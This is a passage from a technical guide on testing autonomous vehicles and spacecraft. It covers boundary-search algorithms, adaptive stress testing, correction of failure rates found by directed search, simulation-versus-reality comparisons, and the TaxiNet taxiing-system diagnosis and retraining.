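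Bryan and colleagues tried several rules on a two-factor mathematical function with a winding boundary. To classify 99 percent of points correctly, random testing needed 617 runs on average. Choosing the point with the largest standard deviation each time needed 207, and the straddle needed 106. Choosing the point with the highest entropy had not reached that accuracy after 10,000 runs, because it kept testing next to one point it had found on the boundary. On another function, however, the straddle needed 963 runs, while a rule that multiplied the chance of misclassification by the standard deviation needed 740.

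The value 1.96, which sets the balance between exploring untested areas and refining the boundary, is arbitrary. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces it with a random number, drawn each round by taking the square root of a value from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This number exceeds 1.96 in about one round in seven, so most rounds stay closer to the estimated boundary and a few explore more widely.

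A Gaussian process can also put the boundary in the wrong place when the system's behaviour changes abruptly, such as when a vehicle switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, explain that the usual smooth versions smooth over such jumps. A score may jump from well below the threshold to well above it without ever equalling it. They therefore train a classifier on the pass-or-fail labels alone. Their method moves along the classifier's current estimate of the boundary and picks a well-spread batch of new tests there. It needed fewer runs than existing methods in many of their examples.

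### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

In the 2010s, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a boundary search for US test ranges, called the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). The straddle requires a threshold, whereas RAPT looks for any place where a small change in the mission causes a large change in the result. It works as follows:

1. A test engineer lists the factors to vary, such as the positions of obstacles, and decides how to score a mission.
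2. The tool simulates a first batch of missions chosen at random.
3. It proposes many more missions at random and estimates how informative each would be.
4. It simulates the most promising batch, updates its estimates and returns to the previous step until the budget runs out.
5. It groups missions with similar results and pairs missions that are close together but ended differently. The closest pairs go to the engineer as candidates for live trials.

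*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process for the third step. It ranks missions by the steepness of the predicted score multiplied by the uncertainty of the prediction, so a mission ranks high only if the score seems to change sharply there and few nearby missions have been run. On mathematical functions with known boundaries, the tool covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many runs as Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way of spreading runs evenly.

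Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data because doubling the number of runs makes the calculation take about eight times as long. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, replaced the Gaussian process with a simpler calculation. For each proposed mission, the tool finds the nearest completed missions and multiplies the disagreement among their results by their average distance from the proposed mission. If three of the five nearest missions succeeded and two failed, six of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the disagreement is 0.6. If all five agree, the product is zero however far away they are, so an isolated pocket of failures among successes can remain hidden.

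The new version was faster and more accurate on the mathematical functions. It covered the boundary in fewer than 1,000 runs with two factors, but needed more than 10,000 to cover 90 percent of it with three. The other methods covered only about half as much with three factors. Adding factors that had no effect on the result reduced the share of runs near the boundary by about 90 percent. Mullins cut this loss to about 15 percent by having the tool estimate how much each factor mattered and shrink the range of the unimportant ones.

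The largest study simulated an underwater vehicle that had to survey several areas, transmit data within a time window and return home. It varied 18 factors, including the start time and the positions of obstacles. Mullins submitted a million runs chosen with RAPT, of which 883,000 were valid, and a million spread evenly, of which 850,000 were valid. RAPT found more of the rare kinds of boundary. Compared with the evenly spread runs, its share of samples on the most common kind was 20 percent lower, and its share on the others was at least 50 percent higher. But its runs were only about 10 percent closer to a boundary on average. Closeness matters in a study this large because a hundredth of the range of start times is about seven minutes. Mullins could not measure how many runs RAPT saved because the true boundaries were unknown. The laboratory also used the tool to plan trials of a real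 underwater vehicle at the Navy's test site at Keyport, Washington.

RAPT also has trouble when results depend on chance. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added random currents and navigation drift to the simulation and ran each of 40,000 missions ten times. The same mission could succeed completely in one run and enter a forbidden area in another. As the drift grew, the boundary between outcomes widened until it filled the whole space of missions. On mathematical functions with similar noise, the search eventually did no better than evenly spread runs, because differences between neighbouring results no longer showed where the boundary was.

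Their remedy was to analyse continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, instead of only pass or fail. A pair of missions chosen by pass or fail might show the same route, with one vehicle drifting just far enough to touch the forbidden area, so engineers would learn mostly about its navigation error. A pair chosen by distance showed the vehicle deciding to go home at different times, which helps engineers understand its decisions.

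### Searching for failures

Some searches look only for failures. The Department of Defense recommends iterative adversarial tests to probe a system for weaknesses. An adversarial test may involve a deliberate opponent, such as a jammer, or a program that arranges ordinary events as unfavourably as possible.

Adaptive stress testing is a version of this for events that unfold over time. At each step of a simulated run, a search program adds a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a movement by a pedestrian. Testers first assign a probability to each possible disturbance. The program then looks for a sequence of disturbances x₁ to x_T that ends in failure and has the largest value of

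log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T),

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, given what has happened so far. Maximising this sum finds the most probable failure. For example, a crash that needs three one-in-ten gusts, with a combined probability of one in a thousand, ranks above a crash that needs a single one-in-a-million gust. A run that ends safely receives a penalty, usually larger the further it was from failing, so near misses steer the program towards a crash. The program often uses reinforcement learning, which improves its choices by trial and reward.

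The probabilities keep the search away from absurd scenarios. Without such limits, a program can make almost any car fail by having a pedestrian jump directly in front of it. Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues warn in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) that poorly constrained reinforcement learning can produce physically implausible failures. They also object that reinforcement learning needs many simulated runs and must be retrained whenever the driving software changes, which is a serious drawback if the software changes every week.

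Awasthi and colleagues used a surrogate instead. They tested a program that plans how a car follows or overtakes a slower vehicle on a straight two-lane road. They first varied the two speeds and the gap between the vehicles at 11 levels each, for 1,331 simulations. The program failed in 108 of them, either by driving off the road or by finding no plan. They then started the search with 15 well-spread runs and fitted a Gaussian process to the results. To choose each further test, they used Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible score function from the process at random and tests the condition where that function predicts the worst result. This method found at least one failure of each kind in all ten repeats, typically in fewer than 100 runs. A greedier rule, which favoured conditions likely to give a worse result than any so far, kept returning to failures it had already found. It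 missed one kind of failure in five of ten repeats with one measure of danger and in two of ten with another.

Comparing about 100 runs with 1,331 overstates how many runs the search saved, because the full grid maps every failure, while the search stopped once it had found one of each kind. Given the number of failures of each kind in the grid, random draws from it would have found both kinds after about 36 runs on average. Awasthi and colleagues also decided when to stop the search by using the grid, which had shown them that there were two kinds of failure. A team testing a new system wouldn't know how many kinds to look for. Directed search should be most useful for failures much rarer than these, which random runs would take a long time to find. For mapping a boundary, the 2026 search by Chandra Shekar and colleagues gives clearer evidence that directed search reduces the number of runs,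 because they checked it against every condition in its grid.

### When the easy region is not easy

The Department of Defense advises testers to drop conditions with a known outcome, but testers usually infer that outcome only from cheap tests such as simulation. If the simulation leaves out a failure, such as the braking caused by wet guardrails, they may never test for it on the track. The department also tells testers to sample a simulation thoroughly so that they don't miss important areas, but thorough sampling does not correct the simulation's mistakes.

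The scoring rule can be wrong too. The simulator used by Chandra Shekar and colleagues had a built-in score that counted a spin as successful if the car ended up within 25 degrees of the right direction, even if it coasted there after the manoeuvre had finished. By this score, the best combination of settings succeeded 54 percent of the time. Under a stricter test, which also required the car to complete the turn during the manoeuvre and stop sliding, the same combination never succeeded, so testers who trusted the built-in score would have classified the worst settings as the safest.

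The remedy is to reserve some accurate tests for the easy region and draw their conditions at random, because testers who choose by hand tend to pick the problems they already suspect. If a fraction q of the region leads to failure, the chance that m such tests reveal at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)^m. Ten tests have a 65 percent chance of finding a fault that affects a tenth of the region, but only about a 10 percent chance if it affects a hundredth. A small reserve can therefore expose broad errors in the model but will probably miss rare failures. Even one unexpected failure is valuable because it casts doubt on the model's predictions for every similar condition.

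Expected information gain supports the reserve if the team accepts that its model might be wrong. Suppose a simulation predicts a failure probability of 0.01 in some region, but the team sees a 10 percent chance that the simulation is wrong there and the true probability is 0.5. The average failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, with an entropy of 0.32 bits. Of this, 0.17 bits are due to chance, so a test would provide about 0.15 bits of information on whether the simulation is right. Another landing in the gusty condition, which already has 1,000 attempts, would provide far less information, even though its result is much more uncertain. The department's advice is therefore sound only where the team has good reason to trust the simulation.

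### Why a search does not give a failure rate

A directed search deliberately collects unusual results. RAPT, for example, ran fewer missions with the most common outcome and more with the rare ones. The proportion of failures among the results depends on how the search chose its tests, so it is not an estimate of the system's failure rate in use.

Suppose the aircraft makes 95 percent of its landings in calm air, where it fails once in 1,000, and 5 percent in gusts, where it fails once in ten. Its overall failure rate is

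0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595,

or about 0.6 percent. A search that makes 900 of its 1,000 landings in gusts would expect about 90 failures, an apparent rate of 9 percent, which is 15 times too high. The error can also go the other way if a search spends most of its runs exploring a large but rarely used region where the system does well.

To correct for this, analysts weight each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of condition x in real use and q(x) is the probability that the search would choose it. They add the weights of the failures and divide by the total number of tests. Here, each failure in gusts has a weight of 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056, and each failure in calm air 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. The 90 expected failures in gusts then count as 5, and the 0.1 expected in calm air counts as 0.95. Dividing the total of 5.95 by 1,000 gives the true rate.

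This is correct on average, but one set of tests can still mislead. With only 100 landings in calm air, the team will usually see no failures and estimate a failure rate of about 0.5 percent. About one time in ten, it will see at least one failure, and a single failure raises the estimate to about 1.5 percent. The team also needs to know how often each condition occurs in real use, and for a new system it may have little more than a guess.

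Reweighting can't recover failures in conditions that the search could never have chosen, where q(x) is zero. The straddle rule causes a related problem because it always picks the highest-scoring candidate, so its choices don't have simple probabilities. The team can avoid both problems by drawing a fixed share of tests at random from all operating conditions, in proportion to how often each occurs in use, and estimating the failure rate from those tests alone. It can then use failures from the directed search to identify what needs fixing.

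## Checking simulation against the real system

A simulation that is easier than reality hides failures and makes the test team overconfident. One that is harder than reality produces false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes both problems.

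Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compares the effects of the same disturbances on a navigation system in simulation and on a physical robot. The simulation revealed 67 percent of the disturbances that made the real robot fail, but 28 other disturbances looked harmless in simulation and sent the real robot out of bounds. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports field tests of six faults found in simulations of small drones. Four also occurred in the field. The other two exposed differences between the simulator and the real drones in failsafe behaviour and in geofences, the virtual fences that limit where a drone may fly.

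### Running the same test twice

In a paired test, the team runs the same scenario in simulation and on real hardware, then compares the results. For the driverless cargo vehicle, both runs need the same speed, light, road surface and software version, and the same obstacle at the same distance. Comparing only whether the vehicle passed would leave out most of the information.

| What to compare | Measurement on the cargo vehicle | Example of a difference |
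|---|---|---|
| Result | Whether it stopped in time | It fails more often on the track |
| Path | Its position and speed throughout the run | It stops in both runs but swerves first on the track |
| Timing | The time from camera image to brake command | The onboard computer takes longer |
| Output of each component | Detected obstacles, planned route, brake command | The real camera picks up the obstacle later |

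Testers can use the Fréchet distance to measure how far apart two paths are. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end of their paths.

The team should repeat each run, because results vary even under the same conditions. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the vehicle stops two metres short of the obstacle on average, both in simulation and on the track, but the standard deviation is half a metre in simulation and 1.5 metres on the track. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the vehicle almost never hits the obstacle in simulation but hits it about one time in eleven on the track.

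Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 132 made direct or matched comparisons between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one type of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes), which makes it hard to tell which differences matter. For example, a simulator's images may become more realistic without its pass and fail results matching the real vehicle's any more closely.

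Safety also limits which simulated trials a team can repeat on the real system. Chandra Shekar and colleagues, who tested software that spins a reversing car, ran their real trials where the simulation predicted the least risk, because a failed spin can end in a rollover or collision. This protects the car but leaves the simulation largely unchecked near the performance boundary, where its errors matter most.

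### Forty-five failures instead of thirty

Suppose the cargo vehicle's team has corrected the wet-road friction in its simulation and widened the scope from single obstacles to cluttered scenes, with parked cars, signs and bins around the obstacle. The team runs 60 track tests on a dry road, all under conditions where the simulation predicts the vehicle will fail half the time. The expected number of failures is 30, but 45 occur.

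If each run fails independently with probability 0.5, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(60 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.87,

so the gap is (45 − 30)/3.87, or about 3.9 standard deviations. A correct simulation would lead to 45 or more failures only about once in 15,000 such trials.

Sixty runs are enough to expose an error this large, but probably not a moderate one. If the true failure probability were 0.6, sixty runs would produce 36 failures on average, only 1.5 standard deviations above the prediction. With the usual threshold of about two standard deviations, the team would detect the error only about one time in three. A match in the totals can also hide errors that cancel out, such as too many predicted failures by day and too few at night. The team should therefore also compare results within each group of conditions, although having fewer runs in each group makes errors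 harder to detect.

### Finding the cause

The 15 extra failures are unlikely to be due to chance if the runs were independent. But if the crew did all 60 runs on one badly worn set of tyres, a single cause affected every run and the calculation overstates the evidence. Repeating a few runs on another day with another vehicle would help to rule this out.

The track crew may also have failed to reproduce the scenario, for example by putting the dummy in the wrong place. The team can check this by rerunning the simulation with the speeds and positions measured on the track. Suppose the vehicle approached slightly faster than planned, and correcting for this raises the predicted failures from 30 to 32. The remaining gap of 13 failures between simulation and track is still more than three standard deviations.

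Next, the team examines the sensor model. A simulated camera may leave out glare, shadows or dirt, so that the vehicle detects obstacles sooner in simulation than on the road. The recordings show that the detection program first reported the obstacles at almost the same distance in both environments. The team then bypasses the program and gives the planner the obstacles' true positions. The extra failures remain, which suggests that the sensor model is not causing them.

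The simulated vehicle's dynamics are also correct here. Once the brakes act, both the real and simulated vehicles take 7.3 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. In other cases, comparing several measurements can expose a fault in the dynamics. Chandra Shekar and colleagues found that their simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll contradicted each other, because a car that accelerates harder sideways should also lean further. They could find this defect only by comparing the simulated data with the real data.

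The remaining possible explanation is timing. The simulation uses a delay of 0.5 seconds between the camera image and braking. On the vehicle's own computer, the delay rises to 0.8 seconds when many objects are in view, so at 10 metres per second the vehicle travels three metres further before it starts to brake. With the longer delay, the simulation predicts 44 failures, close to the 45 observed.

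Delays like this are easy to miss on a development computer. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a model may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's limited hardware. The Department of Defense says that some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation can make the results less realistic.

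### Repairing the model without hiding the next error

The team now has to rerun every simulated test whose result could depend on the longer delay. This includes the cluttered scenes on wet roads, even though the track tests were all on dry roads. The team can keep the earlier results for single obstacles if its recordings confirm that the delay there was half a second. It can also keep the failures in cluttered scenes, because a longer delay can't help the vehicle stop. Rerunning a random sample from both groups as a regression test would show whether this reasoning is sound.

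The map of the performance boundary was based on the old results, so it has to be updated, along with any surrogate fitted to it and the list of conditions for the next track trial. The longer delay also lowers the wet-road speed limit for a 40-metre detection range from about 57 kilometres an hour to about 53. The track results remain valid because they did not depend on the simulation.

The team could have made the simulation match the track trial without finding the true cause. At 10 metres per second, the real vehicle needs 15.3 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction of 0.7. An engineer who looked only at this distance might have kept the half-second delay and lowered the friction to 0.5, which gives 15.2 metres. The match would not extend to other speeds:

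| Speed, metres per second | Real stopping distance, metres | Distance with the wrong repair, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 45.1 | 50.8 |

The wrongly repaired simulation is too optimistic at low speeds, where the vehicle is most likely to be near pedestrians, and too pessimistic at high speeds. It would also wrongly show no improvement if the designers sped up the detection program until the real delay was half a second, because it already uses that delay.

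Measuring the delay and the friction separately avoids this mistake. The team can also set aside 20 of the 60 track runs at random before looking for the cause, and use them only to check the repaired model. Good agreement with the other 40 is weak evidence, because the team chose the repair to fit them. For surrogates, the Department of Defense recommends checking for this kind of overfitting and analysing the residuals, which are the differences between predicted and measured results. Analysing the residuals would also work here if the track runs covered several speeds, because the errors change direction as the speed rises.

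*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes a simulated vehicle that matched the real one better in right turns than in left turns. The researchers sent identical steering commands to a small real vehicle and its simulated copy. The simulated turning radius was 0.16 metres too small in right turns and 0.81 metres too small in left turns, where the error was 45 percent of the real radius. They suspect that the copy was calibrated on right turns, which the real vehicle makes more tightly than left ones.

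### Replaying simulated pedestrians on a track

In an early study, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated cases on a track. They tested a car running Apollo, an open-source driving program, as it turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A run failed if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

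About 2 percent of the 1,294 simulated cases failed. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to test on the track, including two failures, three successes close to the failures, and two successes far from them. Seven cases picked at random would most likely have included no predicted failures. The team then made 23 runs at a test site in California, using a dummy on a motor-driven platform.

The predicted failures occurred in five of eight runs (62.5 percent), and one of them was a collision. The predicted successes held in 14 of 15 runs (93.3 percent). The exception was a near miss in a marginal case, where the car came within 1.94 metres instead of the predicted 5.85. The simulation was clearly useful for finding dangerous cases, but the samples are too small to give precise rates. If the runs are treated as independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of predicted failures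 that recur is about 24 to 91 percent. All five runs of the two safest cases succeeded, but that would happen more than half the time even if one run in ten failed on average.

Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The platform could not start automatically, so someone had to start it by hand when a timer ran out. In five runs of one case, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated the recorded conditions of four track runs, five times each. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or time. The real and simulated paths differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the five simulations of the same run differed from one another by about 1 to 4. The gap remained even with the recorded conditions, and one possible cause was that the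 simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope.

The recordings also helped explain the six unsafe runs. In the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it made unsafe plans, such as switching back and forth between yielding and overtaking. Comparing only passes and failures would not have distinguished these causes.

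This evidence was expensive. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for around 25 runs.

### A small car in four test environments

Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) used a small car on indoor tracks to find out which simulated parts caused the mismatches between simulation and real driving. They compared pure simulation and real driving with two mixtures of them. In one, the real car moved, but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the other, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

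They tested two driving systems. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other had separate programs for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and following it. On an easy course, both systems succeeded in every environment. On a harder course and in an unfamiliar room, the numbers of failed runs were very different:

| System and course | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Real driving |
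|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator therefore predicted too many failures for one system and too few for the other. For the camera system, even the direction of the error changed from one room to the other. A single correction, such as adding 10 percent to every predicted failure rate, would not have worked.

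To find the cause of the depth-sensor system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated ones then succeeded, and the Fréchet distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. This suggested that the failures came from errors in detecting obstacles, which the simulator's ideal sensor data had hidden. On the harder course, the camera system did worse in simulation than in reality, because it had learned from real images and the simulated ones looked too different.

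The failure counts also did not show some differences. When the depth-sensor system drove the real car with simulated sensor data, it hit a different obstacle than it did in real driving.

These results come from few runs, a toy-sized vehicle, simple tracks and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that these limitations may have widened the gap, but they expect similar problems in full-sized vehicles. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data gave the closest match in their study. But it requires a real vehicle moving in real time, so it can't replace large-batch simulation.

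### A learned controller from simulation to orbit

A satellite encounters fewer surprises than a car, and its motion follows well-understood equations. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes taking a neural network from simulation to orbit on a small satellite. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, chose which directions the satellite should point. It had to aim a sensor in an assigned direction while keeping the Sun at least 45 degrees from the sensor's line of sight.

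| Stage | What the team tested | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation, thousands of runs | The network with textbook equations of motion | Performance across many cases, including searches for failures |
| More detailed simulation | The network with a model of the actual satellite | More confidence in its performance |
| Processor in the loop, ten tests | The network on the flight processor, connected to a simulation | Commands came too often, and the software miscalculated some of them |
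| Hardware in the loop, eight tests | The same set-up with a copy of the satellite's attitude control board | Behaviour with real control electronics, close to what later occurred in orbit |
| Orbit | The complete satellite | The network kept the sensor safely away from the Sun |

The processor tests exposed two faults. The network sent new commands before the satellite had settled from the previous manoeuvre, so the engineers made it send commands less often. They also found an error in how the pointing commands were calculated. A test that only checked whether the software ran on the processor could easily miss both faults. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the processor has to be connected to a simulation that responds to its commands, because many older tests only feed it recorded data.

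In orbit, the sensor followed its assigned direction until the Sun came too close, then turned away as intended. The satellite's simulated and actual attitudes usually differed by less than five degrees. The difference was largest while the satellite was settling after big turns.

Hobbs and colleagues made these comparisons after the flight, starting their simulations from the satellite's actual initial conditions. This is a good test of the simulated physics but not of how precisely the team could have predicted the flight in advance. They consider exact prediction almost impossible because nobody can know a satellite's starting state precisely days or weeks ahead. Before a flight, they use simulation to predict trends and likely limits.

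For future missions, the team would shorten the two middle laboratory stages. Most design changes and stress tests would take place in the simple simulation. Processor tests would concentrate on timing, interfaces and integration, and hardware tests would cover only high-risk scenarios or final designs. The close match between stages supports this plan for similar controllers. But the team had not yet injected faults such as a broken sensor, or measured the forces from the satellite's actuators, so it had limited evidence of what longer hardware testing might reveal. It also skipped tests with moving robots in a laboratory because the network did not have to interpret images. A spacecraft that steers by camera would need these tests more.

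### Correcting an estimate with a few real runs

Even a good simulation will retain some error. If a team only wants to know the system's average performance, it can measure the error on a few paired tests and subtract it from a large batch. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the estimate

average of the simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result).

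The second average comes from the paired tests. Suppose the cargo vehicle completes 92 percent of 10,000 simulated deliveries. In 60 paired deliveries, it succeeds 55 times in simulation and 52 times in reality. The average difference is −3/60, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 87 percent.

The team must draw the paired deliveries at random from the conditions of use, as it would to estimate a failure rate. It cannot reuse the 60 track runs near the performance boundary, because the simulation's error may be much larger there.

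This correction saves real tests only if the simulated and real results rise and fall together. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a version that gives the simulated results more or less weight according to how well they predict the real ones. With n paired tests, k additional simulations and a correlation ρ between the paired results, the variance of the best estimate, compared with that of an estimate from the n real tests alone, is

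1 − ρ² × k/(k + n).

Adding more simulations cannot reduce the remaining fraction of the variance below 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. Simulations can remove up to 81 percent of the variance when the correlation is 0.9, but only up to 25 percent when it is 0.5.

Luo and colleagues tried this on real driving at intersections, using a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. By combining 138 paired results with 781 additional simulations, they estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle as precisely as they would have from 807 real drives. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, which is unusually high. For a walking robot, it was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulations to 200 paired tests reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1 percent. They then used 50 of the pairs to learn a better prediction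 of the real results and kept the rest for the estimate. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only about 6 percent, partly because fewer pairs remained.

Badithela and colleagues found a similar limit with a robot arm that picked up objects. At correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, simulation saved about 20 to 25 percent of the real trials. When the correlation was close to zero, it saved none. They improved the match by giving the real and simulated runs the same random seed and by averaging each simulated result over many slightly different starting positions.

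A simulation is useful for evaluation if its results predict the real ones, even if it does not look realistic. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) raises the question of whether a deliberately mismatched simulator might sometimes be better for evaluation than a closely matched one.

The method estimates averages, so it does little to detect rare dangers. If one drive in 10,000 ended in a crash, the average distance to other vehicles would barely change, and 138 real drives would probably not include such a crash.

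## From a failure to a redesign

When a system fails in both simulated and real tests, the team has to change the system, its operating conditions or its requirements, because correcting the simulation won't fix the failure. To do this well, the team needs to reproduce the failure, find the conditions that cause it and locate the component at fault. It then chooses a remedy and tests the changed system, including in situations that the old version handled well.

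### The failures in TaxiNet

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies these steps to TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype that steers an aircraft along a runway on the ground. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

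Boeing did not tell the testers at the University of California, Berkeley, which images it had used for training, so they did not know in advance what the training data lacked. They ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each in the flight simulator X-Plane, with random times of day, weather, starting positions and headings. Because some runs started as far as 8 metres from the centreline, the aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and then had to stay there. It did so in only 55.2 percent of the runs, and in 9.1 percent it left the runway.

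The testers scored each run by how comfortably it met the requirement or how badly it missed, and plotted the scores against each condition. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. On clear afternoons the results swung between good and bad, which was harder to explain because the images were bright and TaxiNet did very well at noon.

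### Reducing a failure to the conditions that matter

The clear-afternoon images all showed the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it as the afternoon went on. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. To check whether it was responsible, Fremont and colleagues repeated the clear-weather runs at many times of day, both with and without shadows in the simulator. The swings disappeared when shadows were turned off.

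This experiment provides stronger evidence than comparing clear and cloudy days, because clouds also change the brightness and colour of the whole scene. It is only possible in a simulator. On a real runway, the team would have to look for indirect evidence, such as whether the failures followed the shadow's position.

Reduction takes more work when a failure occurs only some of the time. Suppose the driverless cargo vehicle hits a crate in 30 percent of runs with rain, low sun and a parked van. The team removes the van, and the vehicle stops in the next run. This is weak evidence that the van contributed to the failure, because the vehicle would have stopped 70 percent of the time anyway. The team needs nine successful runs in a row before the chance of getting them at the old failure rate drops below 5 percent (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Conditions can also act together. If the vehicle fails only when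 low sun reflects off a wet road, removing either the sun or the rain prevents the failure, and the team should record both as necessary.

A reduced failure is useful only if other people can repeat it. The Department of Defense wants each failure report to describe the failure's cause and the steps to reproduce it.

### Locating the component at fault

To find out which of TaxiNet's two main components was causing failures, its testers replaced the network's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading with the true values and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft met the requirement every time, which meant that the network's errors had caused all the failures.

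A larger system has too many components to diagnose by substitution alone, and some failures on the road happen only once. In these cases, the team depends on internal decision records, which show what the software perceived, what it expected to happen and why it chose an action. The Department of Defense calls the equipment for collecting them cognitive instrumentation. In the case of the cargo vehicle and the crate, an engineer would read the records in the order the data flowed. If the crate is missing from the camera image, the engineer checks the sensor first. If it is in the image but not in the list of detected objects, the vision program missed it. If the program detected it and the planner ordered braking in time, the engineer checks the brakes.

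Testers can use such records to distinguish a coding error from an unsuitable algorithm, too little training data or a hardware fault. However, recording is expensive to build into a system and produces a great deal of data. The records may also show that a network missed the crate but not why, in which case testers need experiments like the one with the shadow.

Engineers can sometimes address an error in one component by changing another. TaxiNet's controller worked perfectly when given the aircraft's true position, but a more cautious controller might have stopped the aircraft when the position estimates began to fluctuate sharply.

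### Choosing a remedy

Fremont and colleagues tried only retraining. The other remedies in this table are possibilities for the same failures.

| Remedy | Example for TaxiNet | Main drawback | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the code | The controller slows down when position estimates jump | It may slow down needlessly | The controller and the whole system, including runs that used to go well |
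| Retrain on new data | The network learns from images with shadows and crossings | It may get worse on other images | Everything that depends on the network |
| Change a sensor | A camera on the other wing, or satellite positioning as a second source | Cost, and failures peculiar to the new sensor | Sensor, network, timing and whole system |
| Restrict the operating conditions | A pilot takes over before the crossing | The system is less useful and must recognise its limits | Recognition of the limit, and the handover |
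| Correct the requirement | A rule for crossings where the centreline is hidden | The team may relax a rule merely to pass | Old results against the new rule, and any new behaviour |

A code change suits a fault that engineers can describe as a rule. A rule for telling a shadow from a painted line is hard to write, so retraining is the natural choice for that fault. Restricting the operating conditions is often the fastest remedy and can protect people while engineers work on a permanent one. But it only works if the system, or someone supervising it, notices when the restriction applies. Restricting an aircraft to cloudy conditions, for example, is a poor remedy because the sun may come out when the aircraft is halfway down the runway.

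Correcting a requirement is legitimate when the old one was impossible or incomplete. An aircraft that starts 8 metres from the centreline cannot be within 1.5 metres of it from the start, so the testers were right to give it ten seconds to get there. If they had extended the limit to thirty seconds because TaxiNet kept missing it, they would have raised the score without improving the aircraft.

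### What retraining did for TaxiNet

The testers generated new training images across the full range of test conditions. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same, so any improvement came from the choice of images.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New images, chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
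| New images, with more from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the first two new versions still failed at the crossing. For the last version, the testers raised the share of training images taken near the crossing from 20 to 50 percent. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, though it typically still strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway, this version did worse than the first two. The training set had not grown, so the extra images of the crossing replaced images from elsewhere.

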